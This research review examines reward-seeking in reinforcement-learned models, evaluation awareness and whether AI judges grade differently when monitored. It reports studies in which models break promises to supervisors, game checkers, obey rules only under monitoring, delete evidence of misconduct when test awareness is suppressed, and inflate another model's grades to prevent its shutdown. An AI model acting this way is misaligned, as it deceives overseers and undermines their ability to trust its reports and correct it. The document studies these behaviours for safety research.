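A weakness of the toy environment is that its prompt contains two conflicting signals, and the model may simply have misjudged which was the real instruction. A capable model may also recognise the conflict as a test. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did this and then wrote its code the way the user wanted.

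Their main experiment avoids both problems by changing what the model believes before the task begins. The researchers made two copies of a checkpoint and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. One copy's documents implied that OpenAI's automatic grader rewards one style of Python code and that users prefer another. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and measured

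grader gap = rate of style f when the grader prefers f − rate of style f when the user prefers f

If the first copy uses style f in 70% of tasks and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows users' preferences over the grader's would have a negative gap.

The opposing preference is essential because without it the researchers couldn't tell whom a model was trying to please. In early trials, they changed beliefs about only one party at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership, for instance, read that EU law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership would want to respect EU law, and adopted the style.

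Højmark and colleagues ran the full version on several checkpoints from o3's capabilities training, before any safety training. They used three style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap between the grader and each of the other parties (users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation) widened over training, while the gaps between those other parties stayed comparatively flat. Reinforcement learning had therefore made the model more responsive to its grader rather than to authority in general.

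The effect was larger in tests of honesty. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they implied that it rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task rather than honesty multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 at the late checkpoint and by about 2 at the earlier one. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

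Two results give good reason to trust the method. The researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short coding tasks, each version showed the largest gaps in favour of its own target. Redwood Research had trained another version to cheat on tests, and its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

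A model's stated reasoning was a less reliable guide to whether it was acting to satisfy a grader. On tests designed to elicit reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least some transcripts, they tried to satisfy the grader without reasoning openly about it.

The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt, made as part of the ARENA course, to repeat the experiment on OLMo 3 before and after its RLVR stage, in which the effect did not appear. Remarks about tests did become more common in the larger OLMo 3 model during that stage, so the result suggests that a model can talk about tests more without becoming more of a reward-seeker. OLMo 3's training may also have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect.

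Some observers doubt that models pursue a grader's approval at all. The LessWrong discussion *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* includes the complaint that Claude Opus keeps trying to appear successful even after agreeing that its users dislike this. On this argument, a model that wanted to please anyone would stop, so Claude must be obeying "an overpowering urge" left over from training. That may explain this behaviour, but it is a poor explanation of the broken promises, because a fixed urge should not have produced a rate of 87% with one set of documents and 9% with the other.

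### Checkers that reject right answers

Outcome-based training depends on programs that check answers, and these programs make mistakes. A mathematics checker may accept "1/2" but reject "0.5". Suppose a model solves 80% of its problems, each answer has two natural forms, and the checker accepts only one of them. Picking a form at random would earn the model reward on about 40% of problems, while always guessing the accepted form would earn it reward on 80% without making it any better at mathematics. Training would then reward the model for reasoning about which form the checker accepts.

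This explanation is a conjecture. Nobody appears to have trained matched models with strict and lenient checkers to see which ones think more about grading. Some evidence from o3 fits the idea. Over training, the model's reasoning included an increasingly wide range of guesses about what a task rewarded, including, in one transcript, that the scoring might look for certain keywords. In another case, a checkpoint found a grading script in its working files and added irrelevant code because the script checked for it. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that models in a controlled environment learned to copy text because this raised their scores on an automatic metric.

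OpenAI saw very little successful cheating in the training environments while o3's metagaming rose. That counts against the idea that o3 learned to think about graders by getting away with cheating, but not against this conjecture, because guessing the expected form of a correct answer isn't cheating.

Some training schemes for judges reward the same kind of guessing. JudgeLRM gives extra reward for matching GPT-4's exact scores, so a judge can earn more reward during training by learning GPT-4's scoring habits, even though those habits don't help it determine which answer is better.

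### Copying from training text

*Training Natural Schemers* argues that the text used to pretrain language models is saturated with descriptions of evaluation, logging and monitoring, although it does not test whether models' knowledge of oversight comes from this text. OLMo 3 also learned from example responses that already contained remarks about being tested.

Copying can explain where the habit starts but not why it keeps growing, because during reinforcement learning a model learns mainly from its own attempts and has no new examples to imitate. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, found that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours that a model picked up in pretraining, and the simulation of hitchhiking traits shows that it cannot amplify a behaviour that is entirely absent. On this account, training text gave o3 a small initial rate of remarks about tests, and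 selection during reinforcement learning then increased that rate.

If that is right, filtering such remarks out of the training text should slow the rise but may not stop it, because training still reinforces a rare habit, though weakly. When Apollo and OpenAI tried filtering, evaluation awareness rose anyway, which is consistent with this.

### Why reward cannot separate two kinds of accuracy

Consider two judges. One is accurate on every item. The other is accurate on items that look graded and careless on the rest. Let q be the share of training items that look ungraded to the judge. Then, for either judge,

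average reward = (1 − q) × accuracy on items that look graded + q × accuracy on items that look ungraded

If every training item looks graded, q is 0 and the last term disappears. The two judges then earn the same reward, so training favours neither. If q were 5%, and the careless judge's accuracy fell from 90% to 60% on those items, its average reward would be 0.885 instead of 0.90. That difference is small, but it would make training favour the other judge.

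Developers usually correct a model that has learned the wrong rule by adding training cases where the right and wrong rules disagree. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may fail with a model that seeks reward, because it will also score well on the new cases if it correctly predicts what the grader will reward. Punishing bad behaviour may have a similar result. OpenAI suggests that training may more easily change a model's guess about what an environment rewards than give it the motive its developers intended.

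Learned behaviour can stay closely tied to grading, as an experiment at Anthropic showed. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Qi and colleagues (August 2026) trained a version of Claude on the most flawed environments they could find, where cheating was often rewarded. The model also cheated on other graded tasks. In ordinary conversations, it behaved no worse than the standard model and refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it would do things it had otherwise refused once the researchers told it that it would be graded and put a visible grader in its environment. A judge with a misleading audit record would instead behave better when graded, but it would rely on the same ability to tell graded work from ungraded.

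### Monitored and unmonitored work in *Training Natural Schemers*

The October 2026 paper *Training Natural Schemers* tests what happens when training rewards only monitored work. The researchers gave an open model, Kimi K2.6, several traits that they considered individually harmless and plausible in a commercial model: a goal of helping as many people as possible over time, a view of rules as means to an end, and knowledge of how oversight works. They never showed it an example of behaving differently when unobserved.

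They then trained the model by reinforcement learning in three workplaces, each with a company rule that made it less helpful to some users. The reward covered the quality of the work and obedience to the rule, and every training episode was visibly monitored. Afterwards, the researchers subtracted the model's rate of obedience without monitoring from its rate with monitoring:

| Workplace | Company rule | Gap before training | Gap after training |
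|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Push the paid plan, whatever the customer needs | 10 points | 95 points |
| Software | Leave free users' code errors unfixed | 1 point | 61 points |
| Question answering | Send sensitive questions to a weaker model | 18 points | 43 points |

The figures after training are averages over four runs, and single runs varied widely. One software run ended at 2 points.

The model's chain of thought largely explained the change. Before training, between 2% and 26% of monitored episodes contained reasoning about oversight as a means to an end, depending on the workplace. After training, at least 92% did in every reported run. A typical argument was that breaking the rule might get the model withdrawn, leaving it unable to help anyone. Evaluation awareness stayed close to zero, meaning that the model reasoned about a reviewer within the story but almost never took the story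 for a test.

Reinforcement learning alone did not cause the effect. A control model without the implanted traits went through the same reinforcement learning, and in two of the three workplaces it showed no difference between monitored and unmonitored work. In the third, it showed some difference, but its reasoning was about following the policy, not about oversight. The comparison is imperfect because the control also received much less training of other kinds. The result appeared in one other open model, partly appeared in a second, and did not appear in Nvidia's Nemotron models.

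It is also unclear how far the behaviour generalises. It carried over from each workplace to the other two, and the model responded to signs of monitoring in formats that were not in its training. It did not carry over to an independent test in which a model can misreport a recommendation to replace it. Training lasted only 20 steps, and in some software and question-answering runs the gap peaked early and then began to shrink. Longer training might have produced a model that obeyed the rule everywhere. The researchers also chose versions of each workplace in which the strategic reasoning was already fairly common, so the results show that the behaviour can occur but provide little evidence of how often it would.

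### What this implies for a judge trained as J1 is

None of these experiments trained an AI judge, so what follows is inference. Every pair in J1's training had a hidden answer key, but many live items have none. The training would therefore give the same reward to a judge that is always accurate and to one that is accurate only when there is a key to match.

A gap between audit and live performance could open even without strategic behavior by the judge. Most of J1's training pairs contain an answer to a slightly different question, so a judge can score well by looking for the answer that is subtly off topic. Suppose the pharmacy uses such a judge to choose between two draft replies about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets. Both are on topic, but one leaves out an important warning. A judge that has learned to look for an off-topic answer won't find one, and may choose based on something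 superficial, such as length. It would do well on audit items built like its training pairs and worse on live ones.

A judge that deliberately relaxed on live items would also need a reason to grade differently when nobody checks, such as a preference for its own writing or a goal that accurate verdicts would hinder. *Training Natural Schemers* supplied such a reason, and J1's reward doesn't obviously create one. The judge might not sort items into graded and ungraded at all. Schoen, one of the metagaming researchers, has written that models seem to reason about the likely graders in many kinds of situation, without drawing a strict line between the two. Such a judge might expect an audit item to be graded against an answer key and a live one by a customer's reaction, and try to satisfy each.

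A serious counter-argument is that plain accuracy may carry over to live items because it is the easier habit to learn. A judge that relaxes on ungraded items must be able to recognise them, and that ability earns no reward in training if every item is graded. The control model in *Training Natural Schemers* mostly did not learn to make the distinction. Good habits can also spread widely. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios aimed at beneficial traits improved scores on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the areas it trained on. However, those scores come from tests, so they can't show how a model behaves when it believes nobody is grading it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of motives that would earn high reward, but says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

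The counter-argument seems the stronger one for a judge built from an ordinary model and trained only to give correct verdicts. It is weaker for a judge built from a general reasoning model that has already had extensive reinforcement learning, because that model may have started tracking its graders long before anyone trained it to judge. Two judges with identical judge training and the same audit score could therefore still behave differently on live items if they started from different models.

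## Does a model behave differently once it notices a test?

Some models behave better when they notice they are being tested. The difference is large in a few experiments and close to zero in others, depending on the model, the test and what the model thinks the test measures. This evidence comes from models that answer requests or carry out tasks, not from models acting as judges.

### Editing the model's reasoning

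In their work on training models not to scheme, Apollo and OpenAI edited o3's reasoning to see whether noticing a test changed what it did next. Their tests gave o3 a chance to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. According to Hobbhahn, o3 took covert actions more often when the researchers removed mentions of an evaluation from its reasoning. It took them less often when they started with reasoning that didn't mention an evaluation and inserted passages that did, taken from o3's own reasoning in other transcripts.

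Both shifts were statistically clear, but awareness accounted for only part of the model's behaviour. Hobbhahn suggests that the model may weigh many things besides whether it is in a test, or that it may still suspect a test after its visible remarks about one are removed. The insertion experiment has a further weakness, because a passage from another transcript may also contain a reminder of the rules. That reminder, rather than awareness of a test, could reduce covert actions.

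These experiments make the project's main result harder to interpret. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, anti-scheming training cut covert actions from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the smaller o4-mini. But some of this training also made the models mention evaluations more often. If recognising a test reduces covert actions, part of the improvement may exist only in tests, and OpenAI acknowledges that greater awareness may have confounded the results. Schoen and Nishitinskaya state more firmly that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

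### Suppressing awareness inside the model

Anthropic changed the model's internal activity instead of its text. Many concepts correspond to directions in that activity, so researchers can strengthen or weaken a concept by adding or subtracting its direction while the model runs, a technique called steering.

For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers collected directions related to testing. Some were features, meaning recurring patterns that an automatic method had picked out of the model's activity. One of these responded to fake or suspicious content. Other directions came from contrasting pairs of statements, such as one in which the assistant is undergoing a test and one in which it is talking with a user. The researchers then suppressed each direction while the model went through tests of misbehaviour:

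| Test | Stated awareness, normal model | Misaligned actions, normal model | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 artificial honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 research-sabotage prompts | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one honeypot, the model works for a company and learns that a compliance scan is about to uncover the model's misconduct. A maintenance window gives it a chance to delete the evidence without leaving a log. Sonnet 4.5 normally refuses, but with the direction for testing suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Its normal response hadn't mentioned a test, so the model may have refused because it suspected one without saying so.

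Suppressing ten random features with equal force produced no misaligned actions on the honeypots, so disruption alone probably doesn't explain the result. But the model deleted the files without reasoning aloud about it, which was unusual, and Anthropic notes that the intervention may have impaired its reasoning. In a separate set of simulated conversations, suppression mostly made the model more willing to follow harmful instructions, but did not make it pursue harmful goals of its own. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, a secondary account, describes a similar pattern in the later Claude Mythos.

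The effect was also limited. Even with awareness suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less on the honeypots than its predecessor, Sonnet 4, which took misaligned actions about 11% of the time. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to suppression, and with some directions suppressed it misbehaved more than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests probably explained some of the improvement during training, but that the model's behaviour had also improved independently of test recognition.

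Steering has a more basic problem. The direction labelled "awareness of tests" may also contain some of the model's tendency to refuse. Suppressing it would then reduce refusals even if awareness had no effect on them. Anthropic thought such overlap unlikely because its contrasting statements did not mention good or bad behaviour.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of overlap in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. The researchers looked for neurons whose activity changed when the model wrote that it was in a test, then held those neurons at their average level from the rest of its reasoning. Holding 5,000 of them almost eliminated remarks about tests. Holding more also made the model refuse fewer harmful requests, even on questions where it had never mentioned a test. On those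 questions, holding 30,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%, while holding 30,000 random neurons lowered it only to 54.5%.

To see how much of this came from a direct effect on refusal, the researchers repeated the intervention while protecting the model's refusal direction. If Δ is the change that the intervention makes to a layer's output and r is the refusal direction with length 1, the protected version makes this change instead:

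protected change = Δ − (Δ · r) r

The second term is the part of the change that lies along the refusal direction. Removing it preserves that layer's usual push towards refusing. The protected version suppressed remarks about tests roughly as well as the original did, but the model refused more often with it.

Feng and colleagues compared the two versions to estimate what caused the fall in refusals. About half (48% to 57%) came from suppression's direct effect on refusal, which has nothing to do with the model noticing a test. Losing the written remarks explained 4% to 10%, though the true figure could well be zero. The remaining 39% to 47% is an upper limit on the contribution of unstated awareness, because it also includes any other internal changes.

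This doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5's result has the same cause, but other evidence also suggests caution. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a paper presented at ICML, tried four steering methods from Anthropic's system cards on Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model. Only one worked, and it changed harmfulness along with awareness. With a new method, the researchers could raise or lower awareness, and harm fell in both cases. If awareness were the main restraint on harmful behaviour, lowering it should have increased harm.

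### Do responses that mention a test refuse more often?

Researchers can also compare responses that mention a test with those that don't, without changing the model. In *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (2026), Aranguri and Bloom, of Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, found that refusals of harmful requests were 3 to 18 percentage points more common among responses that mentioned a test.

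Such a gap can appear even if the remarks have no effect, because a blatantly harmful prompt may make the model both suspect a test and refuse. Suppose a model gives 100 responses to blatant prompts and 100 to mild ones. It refuses 90% of the blatant prompts and mentions a test in half of those 100 responses. It refuses 30% of the mild prompts and mentions a test in a tenth of those responses. Within each group, the refusal rate is the same with or without a remark. Across all 200 responses, however, the model refuses in 80% of those with a remark and 51% of those without.

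Comparing responses to the same prompt reduces this problem. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, took 500 responses from the open model Qwen3-32B to each of about 50 Fortress prompts that had drawn many remarks about tests. Across all the responses pooled together, the model refused 63.3% of the time when it made such a remark and 36.3% when it didn't, a gap of 27 points. The gap fell to about 21 points when every prompt counted equally, so differences between prompts seem to explain some of the pooled gap, but not most of it.

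Even for a single prompt, a remark about being tested may result from caution that the model had already developed. Aranguri and Bloom tested this in Kimi K2.5 by stopping its reasoning just before or just after such a remark and letting it continue. They found that the remark made refusal more likely. Zhuang and Aranguri tried the same method on Qwen3-32B, but when they restarted responses from before the remark, about two thirds made a similar remark again, usually within a few sentences. The prompt and earlier reasoning seem to have already made the remark likely in that model, so removing it did little to remove the suspicion.

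### Eight models that barely changed

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour* (Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, 2026), the broadest study, found little effect. It tested eight open reasoning models, including Kimi K2.5, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-R1, on four sets of 500 items: harmful requests, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, moral dilemmas and political statements.

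They compared responses in three ways:

1. They sampled ten responses to each prompt and compared those that mentioned a test with those that didn't.
2. They inserted a remark about a test into reasoning that had none. As a control, they inserted a sentence in which the model reflected on its thinking without mentioning a test.
3. They cut reasoning off before its first remark about a test and resampled until the model finished without one. The control restarted after the remark, so it involved the same cutting and resampling.

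They measured the differences with Cohen's ω, which is 0 when the answers being compared have the same distribution. By convention, 0.1 is a small effect and 0.3 a medium one. Inserting a remark about a third of the way through the reasoning had an effect of at most 0.06 on any of the four sets, and removing remarks had an effect of at most 0.12. The natural comparison showed shifts of up to 3.7 percentage points, mainly on harmful requests. Answers to the tempting scenarios hardly changed in any model under any method.

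A remark inserted at the start had more effect. On political statements, it moved answers 11.3 points towards neutrality, whereas the same kind of remark a third of the way through had almost no effect. Knecht and colleagues suggest that models settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards. Another possibility is that an early remark has more effect because more reasoning follows it.

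The study may understate the effect on safety, because the models already behaved well on most items. If a model gives a safe answer 97% of the time, awareness can improve its score by at most three percentage points. The removal experiment also had trouble removing awareness, because models often brought up the test again after the cut. Many attempts reached the limit of 20 without producing reasoning free of such mentions.

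### Why the studies disagree

Differences between models explain some of the disagreement. In Knecht and colleagues' insertion experiment, Qwen3-32B accounted for most of the shift on harmful requests, while the other seven models barely changed. Averages can also hide opposite changes. On political statements, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b moved 26.1 points to the left, while other models that shifted became more neutral.

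The choice of model can't be the whole explanation, because Kimi K2.5 appears in both studies. A remark about a test made it refuse more on Fortress but hardly affected its answers to Knecht and colleagues' harmful requests. Fortress disguises harmful requests elaborately, so a model may be undecided about whether to help. Knecht and colleagues used no such disguises, and a remark is less likely to change the outcome when the model would refuse anyway. This explanation may also apply to Anthropic's tests, where suppressing awareness changed behaviour on the honeypots but not on financial crimes.

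What the model thinks the test measures matters too. Zhuang and Aranguri separated remarks about tests of ability, such as whether the model can follow complex instructions, from remarks about tests of its limits, such as whether it will refuse. Qwen3-32B's refusal rates on the Fortress prompts differed widely:

| What the response says about a test | Refused |
|---|---|
| No mention of a test | 34.7% |
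| The user is testing its ability | 42.6% |
| The user is testing both | 54.1% |
| The user is testing it, with no purpose given | 77.2% |
| The user is testing its limits | 79.8% |

To check whether the remarks caused the difference, the researchers inserted sentences into reasoning that hadn't mentioned a test. With the neutral sentence "the user might be testing me", the model refused 58.7% of the time. A sentence about its ability to follow complex instructions lowered the refusal rate to 48.8%, and one about its ability to refuse raised it to 70.7%. Ten of the eleven sentences moved the refusal rate in the expected direction compared with the neutral one. A second model, OLMo 3, showed a similar pattern.

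Every inserted sentence, including those about ability, raised the refusal rate above the original 42.3%. Zhuang and Aranguri describe the two kinds of remark as having opposite relationships with refusal, but this is true only in comparison with the neutral sentence. The experiment also had no control sentence unrelated to testing. All the sentences began with "Wait", so some of the increase may have come from interrupting a model that was about to comply. The wording could also act as a hint, since a sentence about refusing may remind a model to refuse whether or not it believes it is in a test.

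Despite these weaknesses, the result helps explain why a general remark about evaluation might have little effect on average. A judge that noticed both plain audit items and honeypots might likewise respond differently to each.

A model's written remarks about a test often seem to be a poor guide to how much the test affects its behaviour. Feng and colleagues could attribute only a small part of the fall in refusals to the missing remarks, and most of the models Knecht and colleagues tested ignored inserted remarks. *Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, an independent researcher's study of about 32,000 responses from six models, found that the framing of the prompt signalled changes in refusal more reliably than remarks in the reasoning did. In the o3 and Kimi K2.5 experiments, however, adding or removing the remarks did change what the model did next.

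Developers still see the effect as a concern, though not yet a large one. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's higher evaluation awareness had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

### Awareness that the model never states

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being in an evaluation in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when the institute asked the models after the interaction, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.5 identified 12.5%. The question itself may prompt the suspicion, so the answers don't show how often either model noticed the test while it was working.

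Anthropic withheld the full results of some extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5. In a passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, the company explained that the model had often said it was in a test, and that it expected the model had also recognised similar scenarios without saying so.

To measure unstated awareness, researchers need some other sign that a model has noticed a test. They can train a model organism to show a harmless habit when it believes it is being tested. Hua and colleagues trained an open model on invented documents in which evaluators prefer Python code with type hints (labels for the kind of data a function handles) and ordinary users prefer code without them. If the model then uses more type hints in a test, it has probably recognised the test.

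The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran its own short study on a simple version of this model. The prompts told the model whether it was in an evaluation or in deployment. When the model could reason first, it used type hints in about 70% of evaluation tasks and 12% of deployment tasks, and it mentioned the evaluation in nearly all of the extra cases. When it had to answer immediately, the rates were about 25% and 11%. It almost never mentioned an evaluation in these answers, so it could act on the information in the prompt without writing it down.

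The researchers then resampled responses that mentioned the evaluation until the model no longer mentioned it. The model still used type hints about half the time, well above the rate when it didn't reason at all, so some of the effect probably passed through reasoning that never named the evaluation. For example, the model might write about "professional coding standards" because it had noticed a test. UK AISI therefore distinguishes awareness that a model states, awareness that shapes its reasoning without appearing in it, and awareness that affects the answer without passing through the reasoning.

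This result weakens conclusions from experiments that remove remarks about tests, including the null result from Knecht and colleagues. A model may suspect a test and act on that suspicion even when its response doesn't mention one. However, the type-hint experiment used very obvious prompts and a very simple behaviour, and small changes in wording greatly reduced the effect.

Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism that hides its awareness more thoroughly. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing AI models that add a section sign to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught it to mention neither the evaluation nor the sign in its reasoning, while still adding the sign to its answers. The sign then showed which prompts the model had recognised as tests.

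When a system prompt identified it as one of the models in the documents, the organism added the sign to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but to only 5.0% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The HarmBench figure rose to 94.3% when the researchers told the organism that it was being evaluated, and the sign almost disappeared on every set of prompts when they told it that it was not. The sign therefore seems to track the idea of evaluation, though the organism mainly recognises exam-style questions as tests without being told. The sign may miss some suspicion of safety tests, because the original model had voiced suspicion about the purpose of 14% of the HarmBench requests.

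The researchers used the sign to check three kinds of tool meant to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity. Each tool had to predict in advance whether the model would write the sign. The best version of each kind had a median score between 0.63 and 0.72 across four sets of prompts, where guessing would score 0.5. On one set, all three scored close to that. The tools could not reliably pick out the prompts that this model had recognised, even though the model relied on fairly obvious clues.

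A direction in a model's activity can influence remarks about tests without predicting them. Heidari and colleagues found that their probe's output barely correlated with such remarks, but stated awareness rose when they steered three of their models towards the "evaluation" side of the same direction. By contrast, *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that steering a model organism made it behave more as it does in tests, without a matching increase in what it said about them.

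Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*, trained models on documents about evaluations. According to Donnelly and colleagues' summary, knowing how tests work may make models score as safer even when they never mention a test. This comes closest to the worry about judges, because researchers searching the models' reasoning would find nothing to explain the better scores. But better scores alone don't show that a model behaves differently on tests. Documents about safety tests also describe which behaviour counts as safe, so a model trained on them might behave more safely in ordinary use as well. To find out, researchers would need to compare its behaviour on tests with its behaviour on matched requests that it doesn't recognise as tests.

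## Do AI judges grade differently when they think they are being watched?

Some models grade another AI model more generously when told in the prompt that nobody is checking, at least when an honest grade would get that model shut down. It is not known whether judges do something similar when they work out for themselves that an item is a test. No published study appears to have compared how successive checkpoints of one model grade items they recognise as tests and comparable items they don't. In the closest experiments, researchers tell the judge in the prompt what its verdict will lead to or whether it is being monitored. Other studies have found that judges do worse in use than in testing for reasons unrelated to noticing a test.

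### Telling a judge what its verdict will do

Gupta and colleagues tested whether a judge's verdicts change when it is told how they will affect the model it is grading. Three judges graded the same 1,520 responses as "safe" or "unsafe" under four system prompts (the standing instructions at the top of a conversation), giving 18,240 verdicts. One prompt contained only a standard line about being a helpful assistant. Each of the other three added a short notice saying either that low scores would lead to the graded models being retrained, that low scores would lead to their permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to their release to millions of users.

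The paper highlights a result from a reasoning judge with 32 billion parameters. On HarmBench, this judge called 33.1% of the deliberately ambiguous answers unsafe with the plain prompt, but only 23.3% with the notice about release to millions of users. Gupta and colleagues had expected that notice to make judges stricter. They had also expected the threat of shutdown to have more effect than the threat of retraining, but on average it had less.

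Most of the effect comes from one benchmark. There are 36 combinations of judge, response type and notice for each of the two safety benchmarks, and the paper's detailed results show how each compares with the plain prompt:

| Benchmark | More lenient | Unchanged | Stricter | Average change in "unsafe" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 30 | 3 | 3 | −2.7 points |
| WildGuard | 16 | 7 | 13 | −0.5 points |

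The paper's summary reports a larger effect than its detailed results show. The summary gives an average fall across the two benchmarks of 2.6 to 3.0 points, depending on the notice, while the detailed results give 1.2 to 2.2. The summary also reports that 58 of the 72 combinations were lenient or unchanged, and that chance would almost never produce so many, but the detailed results contain 56.

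That calculation wrongly counts unchanged results as lenient and treats all 72 results as independent, even though groups of three share a baseline. If a judge happened to grade a set of responses strictly with the plain prompt, all three notices would appear to make it more lenient. Averaging each group of three leaves 24 results, of which 17 are more lenient, 5 are stricter and 2 are unchanged. Excluding the unchanged ones, a split that favours leniency this much would arise by chance a little under 1% of the time. The notices therefore probably had some effect overall, but on WildGuard alone the split is only 6 to 5.

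The third benchmark, MT-Bench, consists of ordinary questions unrelated to safety. On these questions, the notices made judges more likely to call a polite refusal unsafe. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the judges were being lenient toward the model they graded. Even with the plain prompt, they called 55% to 77% of these refusals unsafe, so they may not have known what "unsafe" meant for such questions.

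Leniency doesn't necessarily make a judge less accurate overall, because a lenient judge passes more harmful responses but also flags fewer safe ones. Qwen2.5-72B graded 450 HarmBench responses whose correct grades were clear. With the plain prompt, it flagged 15 safe responses and passed 6 openly harmful ones. With the notice about shutdown, it flagged 11 safe responses and passed 12 harmful ones. The number of harmful responses it passed doubled, but its accuracy only fell from 95.3% to 94.9%. Chance could explain some of an increase this small, but an operator who tracked only overall accuracy would hardly have noticed it.

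### What the notices actually changed

The experiment had no neutral notice as a control. All three notices began with the words "IMPORTANT CONTEXT" and described the grading as an evaluation, while the plain prompt did neither. A notice of similar length about something like the company's file formats would have shown whether any official-looking text makes these judges more lenient. That explanation is more plausible because threats and rewards moved verdicts in the same direction. Gupta and colleagues suggest instead that training has made models tend to avoid conflict whenever an evaluation seems important.

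Some of the reasoning judge's changed verdicts may also reflect random variation. Gupta and colleagues ran it at a setting that lets its answers vary between attempts, and collected one verdict per response under each prompt. They did not run the plain prompt a second time, so it is unknown how many verdicts would have changed anyway. They tested the five largest shifts and found each statistically significant, but the largest of many shifts tend to pass such a test even if chance produced part of them. The other two judges ran at a setting that removes most of this variation, and their ambiguous HarmBench verdicts also became more lenient.

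Gupta and colleagues also report that the reasoning judge never mentioned the notice in 4,560 chains of thought. If true, this would mean reading a judge's reasoning can't reveal this kind of bias. But they searched for a list of phrases, so they would have missed a judge that wrote "this model could be taken offline". A count of zero is also suspicious, because the list included "consequence", "production" and "permanently". Thousands of passages about harmful requests should contain at least a few of these words by chance, for instance in "drug production". The search may not have covered the full reasoning, and the detailed results account for only 3,460 of the 4,560 verdicts.

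The experiment provides little evidence about reinforcement learning. The reasoning judge was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned to reason by imitating text from DeepSeek-R1 and did not go through that model's reinforcement learning. On HarmBench, its average shift was 2.9 points, compared with 2.7 and 2.4 for the two judges that give a verdict without first reasoning at length.

It also does not directly address the question about audits, because the prompts told the judges what was at stake for another model but not whether anyone would check the judges' own work. The notice about shutdown came closest, since it called the work "a critical safety audit". If that wording suggested to the judges that they were being watched, it did not make them stricter overall.

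The result still matters for anyone designing honeypot items. In the pharmacy example, the honeypot includes a warning that one more rejection will get the chatbot shut down. If that warning alone makes the judge lenient, the judge will do worse on honeypots than on live replies, and the audit will understate its accuracy. Conversely, if the prompt for live work mentions consequences and the prompt for plain audit items doesn't, the audit will make the judge look stricter than it is.

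The choice of audit items may also hide the effect. On HarmBench, the notices lowered the rate of unsafe verdicts by 5.9 points on average for ambiguous answers and by 1.6 points for the other kinds. An audit item needs a correct verdict that everyone accepts, so operators have good reason to choose clear cases, where the wording of the prompt seems to matter least.

### Grading another model, with and without monitoring

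Research on peer preservation, the tendency of some models to protect other models from shutdown, comes closer to testing the effect of being watched. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (ICML 2026), Potter and colleagues found this tendency in all eight models they tested, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Some of the models' methods, such as copying another model's files to a different server, have little to do with judging. But in several scenarios a model grades another model's work, and one of these compares grading with and without monitoring.

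The team's follow-up, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes the grading task. The model works for a fictional company called OpenBrain and scores 20 answers from another AI agent. In one version, the answers are to questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. Under company policy, an agent that averages below 80% will be shut down. The researchers chose answers that fall below that threshold, so honest grading leads to shutdown.

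The model also reads a summary of its history with the other agent, which covers 47 rounds of cooperation games and ends in a trust score. The score is 9.5 out of 10 for a cooperative partner, 5.2 for a mixed one and 2.1 for an uncooperative one. The prompt doesn't ask the model to protect the agent. To measure the effect of the shutdown threat, the researchers take the rate at which the model inflates scores when the policy mentions shutdown and subtract the rate when it doesn't, which removes ordinary grading mistakes from the result.

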